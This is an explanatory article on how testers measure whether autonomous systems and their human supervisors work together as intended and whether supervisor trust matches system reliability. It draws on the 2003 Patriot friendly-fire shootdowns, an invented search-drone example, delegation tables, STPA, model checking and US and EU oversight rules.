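# Measuring how well an autonomous system works with its human supervisor, and whether the supervisor's trust matches its reliability

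## What is measured, and why good performance alone is not enough

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks without continuous human control. Most still have a human supervisor, or operator, who assigns tasks, monitors the system and can intervene. Air defence batteries, search drones and software agents can work this way. Testers assess whether the human and the system interact as the designers intended, including whether tasks pass between them when they should. They also assess whether the supervisor trusts the system as much as its reliability warrants.

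There is no settled method for measuring how well an autonomous system works with its human supervisor, or whether the supervisor's trust matches the system's reliability. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the government teams that test military systems, describes its own models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers also need to score the mission itself, such as whether the pair found the missing person or stopped the incoming missile. That score is not enough, because when the machine makes no mistakes, a supervisor who checks its work will get the same score as one who has stopped looking.

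### One operator and a search aircraft

In an invented example, one operator on the ground supervises one uncrewed aircraft looking for a missing hiker. The aircraft flies to the search area (transit), sweeps it with a thermal camera while onboard software flags heat sources that might be a person (search), circles a flagged spot so that the operator can judge the pictures (confirmation), and flies home (return).

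The operator's job changes along the way. Engineers describe the change by her position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop monitors and may intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts without human oversight. One aircraft can go through all three in an afternoon:

| Phase | What the aircraft does | What the operator does | Her position |
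|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Follows a route she has approved | Watches the map, can redirect it | On the loop |
| Search | Sweeps the area and flags heat sources, even where a ridge blocks the radio link | Watches the feed while the link holds | On the loop, then out of it |
| Confirmation | Circles the spot and sends pictures | Decides whether to send a rescue team | In the loop |
| Return | Flies home and lands | Watches, can choose another landing site | On the loop |

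So the question "is there a human in the loop?" has no single answer for this aircraft. The operator's actual role can also differ from her documented one. If she spends the transit phase writing up her last mission, she is out of the loop, even though she is on the loop according to the manual.

### Trust, and what it gets confused with

Most researchers in this area use the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on why people rely on machines badly. It defines trust as an attitude, specifically the supervisor's expectation that the system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) adopted this definition partly for its emphasis on risk. Suppose the operator watches the aircraft rehearse over an empty field and find a dummy whose location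 she already knows. She may form a good opinion of the aircraft, but she has not yet had to trust it, because she has nothing to lose if it fails.

A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, such as reliability, safety and understandability. Scharowski and colleagues distinguish it from perceived trustworthiness, which is the supervisor's estimate of those properties. Either can change without the other. For example, if a designer adds a green frame around every heat source on the display, the operator may think better of the detector even though the detector itself has not improved.

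Reliability is the proportion of cases in which a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. It is the part of trustworthiness that testers can most easily measure. A single overall figure can hide differences between conditions. For example, the detector might find nearly everyone on open grass but miss many people under trees, and the overall figure would not be accurate for either terrain. High reliability at one task also doesn't make a system trustworthy overall. An aircraft that finds every hiker but flies over them at head height is reliable at searching but unfit to use.

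Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the system act, accepting its output or leaving it unwatched. An operator who is short of time may accept the detector's all-clear over a forest while privately doubting it, and her colleague may trust the detector completely but still inspect every frame because the procedure requires it. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, since a machine may have many modes between fully on and fully off. Trust and reliance do influence each other. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the machine completely.

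Calibration is how closely the supervisor's trust matches the system's reliability in each task and condition. Lee and See compared trust with trustworthiness as a whole, but reliability is a narrower standard and easier to quantify. The aim is a closer match rather than more trust. If the detector works poorly under trees but well over open grass, an operator who expects little of it in both places is well calibrated only under trees. Expressing the match as a number requires a formula and a common scale for trust and reliability.

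Poor calibration can do harm in either direction. *Humans and Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, 1997) gave the two errors their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions", in Lee and See's wording, and rely on automation where they should not. Disuse is under-reliance, in which people reject capabilities that the automation really has. In the search example, misuse is accepting the all-clear over the forest and sending the ground team to the next valley while the hiker lies under the trees. Disuse is searching open ground again by flying over it by hand until dark, when the detector had already cleared it correctly.

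Either mission might still end well, for instance if the hiker walks out of the forest on his own. The mission would then score as a success, but the operator would still have the same habit in the next search.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of the problem is Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, which consists of a radar, a crewed control station and a set of launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the system to fire (human in the loop). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it (human on the loop). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping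 a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is far more cluttered.

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Yet the system did very well at its assigned task. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine interceptions in nine attempts against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success, and judged the missile defence "a substantial success".

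Those nine interceptions are only one measure of reliability. Over the same weeks, Patriot destroyed two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in every 20,000. That rate is low, but a crew looking at a threat symbol needs to know how often the system is right when it is ready to fire. Patriot engaged eleven targets and two were friendly, so about 18 per cent of its engagements were mistakes. Eleven is a very small sample, and the system's own error rate would be higher if crews dismissed any false tracks before firing. A large share of mistakes is still plausible, because the Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, and at that ratio even a rare misclassification can account for many of the alarms.

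The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the standard electronic challenge, identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because the power supply to its IFF equipment had failed without any warning in the cockpit. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

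The board named eight contributory factors, including classification criteria so broad that they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, a second set of IFF codes that nobody had loaded, and communications equipment still on its way from the United States, which left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace. It also cited the Army's firing doctrine and training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. By contrast, the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which investigated for the American side, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

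On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also detected the "missile" and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the others more believable, and the operators grew "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing one hostile missile. The summary did not explain why they were wrong. A republished copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports another of the summary's findings, that the soldiers had violated procedures for bringing the launchers to launch status.

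According to Hawley, after the Tornado was lost, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. When the false track appeared, which he attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and had already classified the track as a valid target, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the jet. The Post's article instead reports that the command centre ordered the launch outright. In Hawley's account, there was a human check, but the person operating it did not know, or did not remember under pressure, what his order would do.

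Both crews nominally provided a human check, but it added little in either case. The crew in the Tornado case had a minute to decide, and nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. In the F/A-18 case, the second opinion came from another Patriot radar. If the interference reached both radars, their agreement reflected a shared error rather than independent confirmation.

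Up to this point the account rests mostly on official findings, with the launcher sequence as Hawley's addition. His explanation of why it happened goes further. He argues that success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, that it then cut crew experience and training, and that it told crews to trust the system without question. In his view an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one, and the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant no more than a warm body at the console. He thinks the blame lies with the organisation. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, and Hawley calls that hindsight bias. (A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.)

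He has some stake in having been right, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, but others separately reached parts of the same conclusion. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, a poor match for skies with many friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on how some of the officers' skills in situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next) had "atrophied" after twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

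It is harder to establish that over-trust was the main cause. The British board listed eight factors, and over-trust was part of one of them. The board also judged that a working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too limited to determine exact causes. Crews can also lose situation awareness for other reasons. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a more recent case, in which the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets and hit one. Investigators blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversight, and found that the captain had low situation awareness, which his team could not help him regain.

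The response to the second shootdown looks like the opposite error. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, as Hawley says, although its record against missiles had not changed. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. Hawley warns that operators who hold the automation back could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack, so he does not think they should trust such systems less across the board. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely, which amounts to calibrating their trust.

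The British summary and the Defense Science Board's describe training, rules and actions, from which one can infer reliance, but they contain no measurement of the crews' trust. The crews may have believed that the system was nearly always right, or they may have had doubts and fired because doctrine told them to engage early. Hawley's remark that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The remedies differ, since a crew with mistaken beliefs needs better information about the system's errors, while a crew that doubts the system but obeys doctrine needs different rules. To tell which explanation was right, someone would have had to ask the crews beforehand how often they expected Patriot to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and then compare their answers with its record.

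## Specifying the intended interaction for each mission phase

In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, a launcher fired because the tactical director ordered it to "ready" while the system was in automatic mode. The software followed its design, and the order made sense to the director. To judge whether the two worked together as intended, a tester would need a written rule for what the system should do after such an order. The fault is in the crew's training or the rule itself if the rule is that the system fires, and in the software if the rule is that the system waits for a second order.

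According to the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook, one of the main difficulties of testing autonomy is that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". A requirement such as "the operator shall maintain effective oversight" has most of these faults. Two testers could watch the same flight and disagree about whether the operator met it.

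### From mission phases to pass or fail statements

Designers and testers can build a usable specification in six steps. First, they split the mission into phases, starting a new one wherever the tasks, the risks or the division of authority change. Each boundary needs to coincide with an event that appears in the flight log, such as the aircraft crossing the edge of the search area. Otherwise a tester who sees the operator look away from her screen can't tell which phase's rules applied.

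They then list the functions in each phase, in enough detail that only one party is responsible for each function. "Searching" is too broad, because it includes pointing the camera, flagging heat sources, judging whether a flag deserves a closer look and declaring ground clear. The operator might be responsible for declaring ground clear while the aircraft does the rest.

The third step assigns authority by specifying who performs each function, who may overrule them, and whether silence counts as consent. The rule on silence is easy to leave out because it matters only when the operator is too busy with something else to reply. As long as she answers every message, an aircraft that waits for her approval behaves the same as one that goes ahead unless she objects.

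The next step is to set limits on the system's authority by area, altitude, time, battery level or terrain. These limits should lie inside the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions the designers built the system for.

The fifth step covers handovers. A complete entry specifies the event that triggers the handover, who receives the task, what information comes with it, how long the receiver has, and what the system does if nobody responds. The receiver needs time to notice the alert, understand the situation and choose an action, so the time allowance should be based on measured handover times. The default action matters just as much, because continuing without a response may be safe over an empty moor but dangerous near an airport.

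Finally, each entry becomes a statement that a test can disprove. It gives the starting conditions, who must act, the action, a limit in time or distance, and the record that will show whether the requirement was met. It also needs a pass rate, because people and detectors don't behave identically every time. If the aircraft must alert the operator in at least 95 per cent of link losses, ten successes in a row are weak evidence, because a system that works only 80 per cent of the time would manage them in about one attempt in nine (0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11). If the trials are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* straight successes is *p<sup>n</sup>*. Testers who want at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a system below the standard therefore need 0.95<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, which takes 59 trials without a failure. A 99 per cent standard takes 299. Few programmes can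 stage 299 live handovers with trained operators, so a team that sets a strict pass rate will also need simulation.

### Levels of automation and interdependence

For the second and third steps, many designers start from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. It divides the work of a human-machine system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For decisions and actions, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978:

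1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
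10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The search aircraft has a different profile in each phase. While sweeping, it gathers and analyses images largely by itself. If it is also set to circle a heat source unless the operator objects in time, it selects that action at level 6. During confirmation it still gathers images, but the decision to send a rescue team stays at level 1, or moves to level 4 if the software recommends an answer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise designers to choose a level by considering first its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

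The main objection to such scales is that they describe how much the machine does but not what the human and the machine need from each other. Patriot's automatic mode is at level 6 because the system fires unless an operator halts it. A version that gave the crew ten minutes to intervene and an independent picture of the airspace would also be at level 6, though it would be far easier to supervise. The scale also mixes what the machine does with what it tells the human, since levels 7 to 9 differ only in the latter. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy altogether, arguing that they focus attention on the computer rather than its collaboration with the operator and wrongly imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission.

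Some evidence supports the use of levels. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and lowered workload. But people coped worse when the automation failed, especially once it had moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The degree of automation therefore helps predict how people will perform, which makes it useful for deciding early on how much to automate, but it's too coarse to test against.

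Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offered an alternative in *Coactive Design* (2014), which is to specify how the human and the machine depend on each other. They name three properties that a joint activity needs:

- **Observability**: each party can see the relevant facts about the other's state and about the task.
- **Predictability**: each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
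- **Directability**: each can influence what the other does.

In their method, interdependence analysis, designers break each task into the capacities it requires and consider different ways of assigning it. For each assignment, they rate whether the performer can do the task reliably alone, can do it alone but imperfectly, needs help, or can't do it. They then rate whether the possible helper can't assist, can make the work more efficient or more reliable, or is essential.

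For example, the aircraft can spot a person under trees on its own, but imperfectly, and the operator's help would make it more reliable. To help, she has to receive the forest pictures while they are still useful (observability), know which areas the aircraft leaves for her to judge (predictability), and be able to send it back for a second pass (directability). Calling the aircraft a level 6 system would not imply any of these requirements. Specifying interaction this way makes the document much longer, and its ratings are the designers' opinions until tests confirm them.

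### Delegation by plays

A fixed table of authority can be too rigid for an operator whose circumstances change. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, borrowed the idea of a play from team sports. A play is a named plan template shared by the supervisor and the automation. The supervisor calls the play and adds as much detail as she wants, such as a goal, part of a plan, or things to avoid. The automation fills in the rest within her instructions.

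The search operator might call "sweep sector" and name only the sector, or she might add that the aircraft should follow the stream first and stay clear of a power line. Each time she calls the play, she chooses how much to automate, and she can choose differently for each part of it. According to Miller and Parasuraman, for a given level of competence in the whole system, delegating more reduces her workload but makes the outcome less predictable to her.

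Parasuraman and colleagues had tested a simple version in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005). Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. When the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In a second experiment, people performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. In a third, flexible interfaces helped more than restricted ones when people supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight. These were short games with little at stake, so they are better evidence about workload and control than about trust. The result with eight robots suggests that a specification should also state how many machines one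 person may supervise.

Plays make testing easier in one respect, because each has a beginning, an end and known defaults, and testers can write requirements for it separately. But every option the supervisor can set multiplies the number of combinations to test.

### A delegation table for the search aircraft

The table below applies the six steps to the running example. All its numbers are invented. A real team would derive its own from the aircraft's performance, the terrain and trials with operators.

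| Phase | The aircraft may | Only the operator may | Handover and time allowance | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Fly the approved route and stray up to 500 m from it | Approve a larger detour | If something blocks the route, the aircraft requests a detour and holds its position. After 2 minutes without an answer, it flies back along the route | When an obstacle blocks the route, the aircraft stays within 500 m of it until she approves a detour |
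| Search | Sweep the area, flag heat sources and clear open ground | Clear forest, using the live pictures | With the link up, the aircraft circles a flagged spot unless she objects within 20 seconds. If the link drops, it records pictures and sweeps on for up to 10 minutes, then climbs to restore the link | With the link up, an alert appears within 2 seconds of each flag, and an objection within 20 seconds keeps the aircraft on its search line |
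| Confirmation | Circle the spot and aim the camera | Decide whether a person is there and send a rescue team | She answers "person" or "no person". After 3 minutes of silence the alert sounds again. When the battery reaches its reserve, the aircraft flies home | Every spot stays on the "undecided" list until she answers, even if the aircraft has to leave |
| Return | Choose a route home and land | Choose another landing site | This phase starts on her order or at the battery reserve. She may change the site until 2 minutes before touchdown | If she chooses another site in time, the aircraft diverts, or reports within 5 seconds that it can't reach the site |

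Each requirement in the last column can be tested. For the search phase, a tester could place heated dummies in a field, have the operator object to half of the flags, and read the aircraft's response times from the log. This would show whether the aircraft obeys her in time, but separate tests would be needed to measure whether she objected to the right flags, how well she understood the situation, and how hard she had to work.

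The search row gives the operator 20 seconds to object. If trials showed that operators with a second task often take 25 seconds to decide, many objections would come too late.

### Finding gaps with STPA and model checking

A table like this can look complete but miss some situations. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding how accidents can happen when every component works but the control between them is inadequate. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, which can be tried on the search row.

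1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that the hiker dies because the ground team searches elsewhere. The hazard that leads to it is a map that shows ground as clear when nobody has examined it properly.
2. **Model the control structure.** The operator sends commands to the aircraft's software, which steers the aircraft and the camera. She gets back pictures, alerts and a map that shades the ground already flown over. Only she can mark forest as clear.
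3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A control action can cause a hazard in four ways: when someone fails to take it, when someone takes it in the wrong circumstances, when it comes too early, too late or out of order, or when it stops too soon or goes on too long. "Mark forest clear" is unsafe if she uses it after the aircraft has crossed part of that forest without a link.
4. **Find scenarios that explain it.** The link drops while the aircraft is over trees. It records pictures and sweeps on, as the table allows. Four minutes later the link returns and the live pictures resume further along. The map has shaded the whole strip, so she assumes that she has seen it and marks it clear.

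Nothing has broken, and both have kept to their written roles. When the link dropped, the operator lost the task of reviewing the forest pictures, and the table has no rule for giving it back to her. A new requirement fixes this. After any link loss, the display must mark forest flown over without a link as unreviewed, and the software must not mark it clear until she has opened the recording. A tester can check this by cutting the link over a forest.

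STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on the analysts' diagram. If the analysts had left the map's shading out of step 2, they would probably have missed the reason for her mistake in step 4.

In formal model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified model can reach and checks whether a stated property always holds. If it doesn't, the program prints a sequence of steps that violates it. John Rushby's *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002) applies the technique to mode confusion, in which the supervisor believes that the system is in a different mode from its actual one. Rushby wrote one small model of an airliner's autopilot and another of the pilot's beliefs about it, gave both the same events, and had the program look for any point at which they disagreed.

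Rushby's example came from a simulator study of the MD-88 airliner. The crew had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot changed by itself to the mode that would level it off. A moment later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled that mode, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain remarked that the altitude setting hadn't armed, but it had armed and then engaged before his adjustment. Rushby's model checker found this kind of divergence automatically.

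The search aircraft has a similar weakness. Suppose it is circling a spot when its battery reaches the reserve level. It changes to the return phase, as specified in the table, while the operator is studying an enlarged picture that covers the status display. She answers "person" and tells the ground team to walk towards the aircraft, which she believes is still circling but is already flying home. A model checker would find the mismatch between the aircraft's state, "return", and the state she believes it is in, "confirmation", and would print the events that led to it. The designers could then add an alert that appears over every picture.

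Model checking could in principle also have exposed the launcher problem in Hawley's account, because a model of Patriot and a model of the director's beliefs would differ after a single order. But someone would first have had to write down what directors believed the order did, and might have noticed the problem while doing so, without a program. Model checking is most useful when the system has too many combinations of modes for a person to trace. Its weakness is that the model of the human usually comes from manuals and interviews, while real operators forget, guess and learn shortcuts. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook includes both STPA and formal verification among its methods.

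### What official texts require

US military testers have something close to a checklist in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests (trials under realistic conditions) of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Paragraph 3.3 lists eight matters of human-machine integration that test agencies must evaluate:

1. The tasks of the system, including its human: what they should do, how, and what might prevent it.
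2. Usability, including the interface.
3. How often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended ones, how fast it responds, and workload.
4. How well the user can predict and interpret its actions across the operating envelope, and when it leaves the expected range.
5. Whether confidence exists between the user and the system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions.
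6. Whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.
7. The instructions and resources that users receive.
8. The operational effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team.

Test plans must also include a strategy for evaluating the team. Of the eight items, the first in effect requires a specification, and the fourth is close to Johnson and colleagues' predictability. Others are less helpful. The third defines workload as how much work the system can handle, whereas human factors researchers normally mean the demand on the person. The eighth lists the team's effectiveness and suitability as evidence for the effectiveness and suitability of the whole, which adds little without a separate measure. The fifth covers whether confidence exists but not whether the system deserves it, so a crew trained to trust Patriot without question might have satisfied it. None of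 the eight has a pass mark, so each programme has to set its own.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department says it will update the text when test procedures for these mature. In a military version of the search aircraft, the manual would cover a detector trained on labelled thermal images, but not a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

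The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook has no such exclusion, but it is advisory and covers only systems that act physically in the world. Neither document therefore covers an office agent built on a language model, even if its supervisor faces the same problems of delegation and handover. The department's companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025), lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as areas to test during development, partly to avoid costly rework.

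The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is binding policy for weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that testers could not score as written. Other clauses come closer to a delegation table. The interface must be readily understandable, for instance by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The directive also sets a limit and a default: a weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that match its operator's intentions, and otherwise end the engagement or get further input from the operator. After a software change, testing must identify any new operating states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order further tests of each one. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms,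 so the search aircraft would be exempt.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It also gave officials 120 days to submit for review, before publication, standard methods for testing national security AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. It's unclear whether a new version had taken effect by December 2026, so testers should check before relying on the 2023 wording.

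The directive's scope may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should include software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. The directive would then cover more supervisors who work at desks. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would give the phrase more force but would not make it easier to test.

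Manual 5000.101 appears to have lasted longer. The renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed it in July 2026 with its original date and no recorded changes.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act (2024) requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article sets no time allowances, so a system could still appear compliant even if its operator reaches the stop button too late. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 is not yet binding on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters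 Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Project requirements do not always follow official principles. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, a project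 needs its requirements early, because designers build to them and testers can only check what they contain.

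## Measuring whether human and system work together as specified

Once a specification exists, testers can compare it with what the operator and the aircraft do, but they still have to decide what to record. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) sorts the possible measures into three groups. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote the briefing for the Pentagon's office of operational testing.

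- **Capability** is what the team can do before the mission starts. It includes the operator's training, the quality of the camera, and whether human and machine hold compatible information about the mission.
- **Interaction** is how the two coordinate during the mission, for example when one steps in to correct the other, or when tasks move between them.
- **Performance** is the result: whether the team succeeded, how long it took and what resources it used.

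Testers already measure the performance of humans and machines separately. The briefing's main argument is that these measurements leave out interaction and do not predict how well the two work together. For example, an operator may be good at judging pictures and an aircraft good at sending them, but if the pictures arrive while she is on the radio, nobody judges them.

A mission exposes such a weakness only if circumstances trigger it. Wojton and colleagues point out that either the human or the system can perform below standard without damaging the outcome. When that happens, the other has compensated, and may not be able to next time.

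They also claim that their framework shows whether a team is effective in general and not just during the observed task. That claim is too strong, because the framework lists and defines things to measure but gives few procedures or pass marks, and testers learn about other tasks only by varying the conditions. Interaction measures are worth collecting because they should help predict results over many missions, but a pair that coordinates perfectly still fails a search mission if it finds nobody.

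### Task success against each partner alone

The simplest measure is the share of missions, or of targets within a mission, that the team gets right. Testers also need to score the operator alone and the software alone as baselines, to find out what teamwork contributes to that share.

Suppose testers hide 100 heated dummies. Operators who fly by hand and watch the plain camera feed find 70, and the detector alone finds 80. Together they find 85, which is five more than the detector alone but nine fewer than expected if the operators and the detector miss dummies independently of each other. In that case, both will miss the same dummy only 6 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), so 94 should be found by at least one of them.

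The nine missing dummies have two likely explanations. The operators may be rejecting correct flags, which better training or a better display might fix. Or the operators and the detector may miss the same dummies, perhaps those under dense trees, in which case the aircraft needs another sensor. Testers can tell which by recording the results for each dummy separately. If the two baseline runs found 93 different dummies between them, the operators and detector lost eight by working together. If the runs found only 86, they lost one.

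Testers need to count false alarms separately, because a team that reports every warm rock as a person will find every dummy. They also need to measure timeliness, which Wojton and colleagues define as either the time taken to complete the task or the time spent focused on it divided by the time assigned to it. Neither definition includes a deadline, so testers have to add one, such as finding the hiker before nightfall.

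Comparisons with the baselines are misleading if the conditions aren't otherwise alike. An operator who has already searched a field remembers where the dummies were, so each condition needs its own, equally skilled operators. The field also shouldn't be very easy, because if everyone finds 99 dummies, the test can't show a difference. The system-alone baseline is partly hypothetical, since only the operator is allowed to send a rescue team in a real mission.

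### Interventions after an injected fault

Supervisors are valuable largely because they handle the system's mistakes, which may be rare. Testers therefore inject faults, meaning they deliberately make the system misbehave without telling the supervisor when. With the search aircraft, they might widen the spacing between strips so that the camera misses some ground, or make the aircraft ignore an objection.

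For each fault, the testers record when it began, when the operator's display first showed a sign of it, when she reacted, what she did, and the deadline for acting. An intervention counts as a success only if the action was right and came before the deadline. If an operator faces 20 faults and takes the right action in time in 14 cases, takes it too late in three, takes the wrong action in one and misses two, her score is 70 per cent. An earlier alert may help with the late reactions, but the wrong action is more likely to call for training.

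Testers also count interventions during fault-free stretches, because an operator could otherwise get a high score by taking over every few minutes whether or not anything is wrong. Wojton and colleagues cite earlier research that found an inverted-U relationship between intervention and team performance, in which some intervention helped and too much did harm.

It is harder to keep operators from expecting faults during a test. In service, the aircraft might fly for months between serious faults, but an operator who sees 20 in one afternoon expects another. Her score shows that she can handle a fault when she is alert, but she might still miss one in the third hour of an uneventful search. Testers can hide a single fault in a long routine session, and analyse each operator's first fault separately from the rest. This requires more operators, because each then supplies only one result.

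The choice of faults also matters, because testers tend to inject failures that designers have already thought of, such as a dead sensor. Testers can find less obvious ones with analyses like STPA, such as the strip of forest that the map shades although nobody has reviewed it. For Patriot, testers could have injected a false missile track that was really a friendly aircraft, to test crews on the mistake they made in 2003.

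### Predicting the system's next action

To find out how well the operator can predict the system, testers can pause at a decision point, ask her what the aircraft will do next, and compare her answer with the log.

Raw percentages are misleading here, because systems mostly carry on with what they are doing. If the aircraft stays on its search line at 80 per cent of the pauses, a person who knows nothing about it can score 80 per cent by always answering "it will carry on". An operator who scores 85 per cent has achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement on that:

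(0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

Testers can learn more from each question by pausing more often just before the aircraft changes course or mode. They should still include some pauses when nothing is about to change, or the supervisor will be able to tell from the pause itself that a change is coming.

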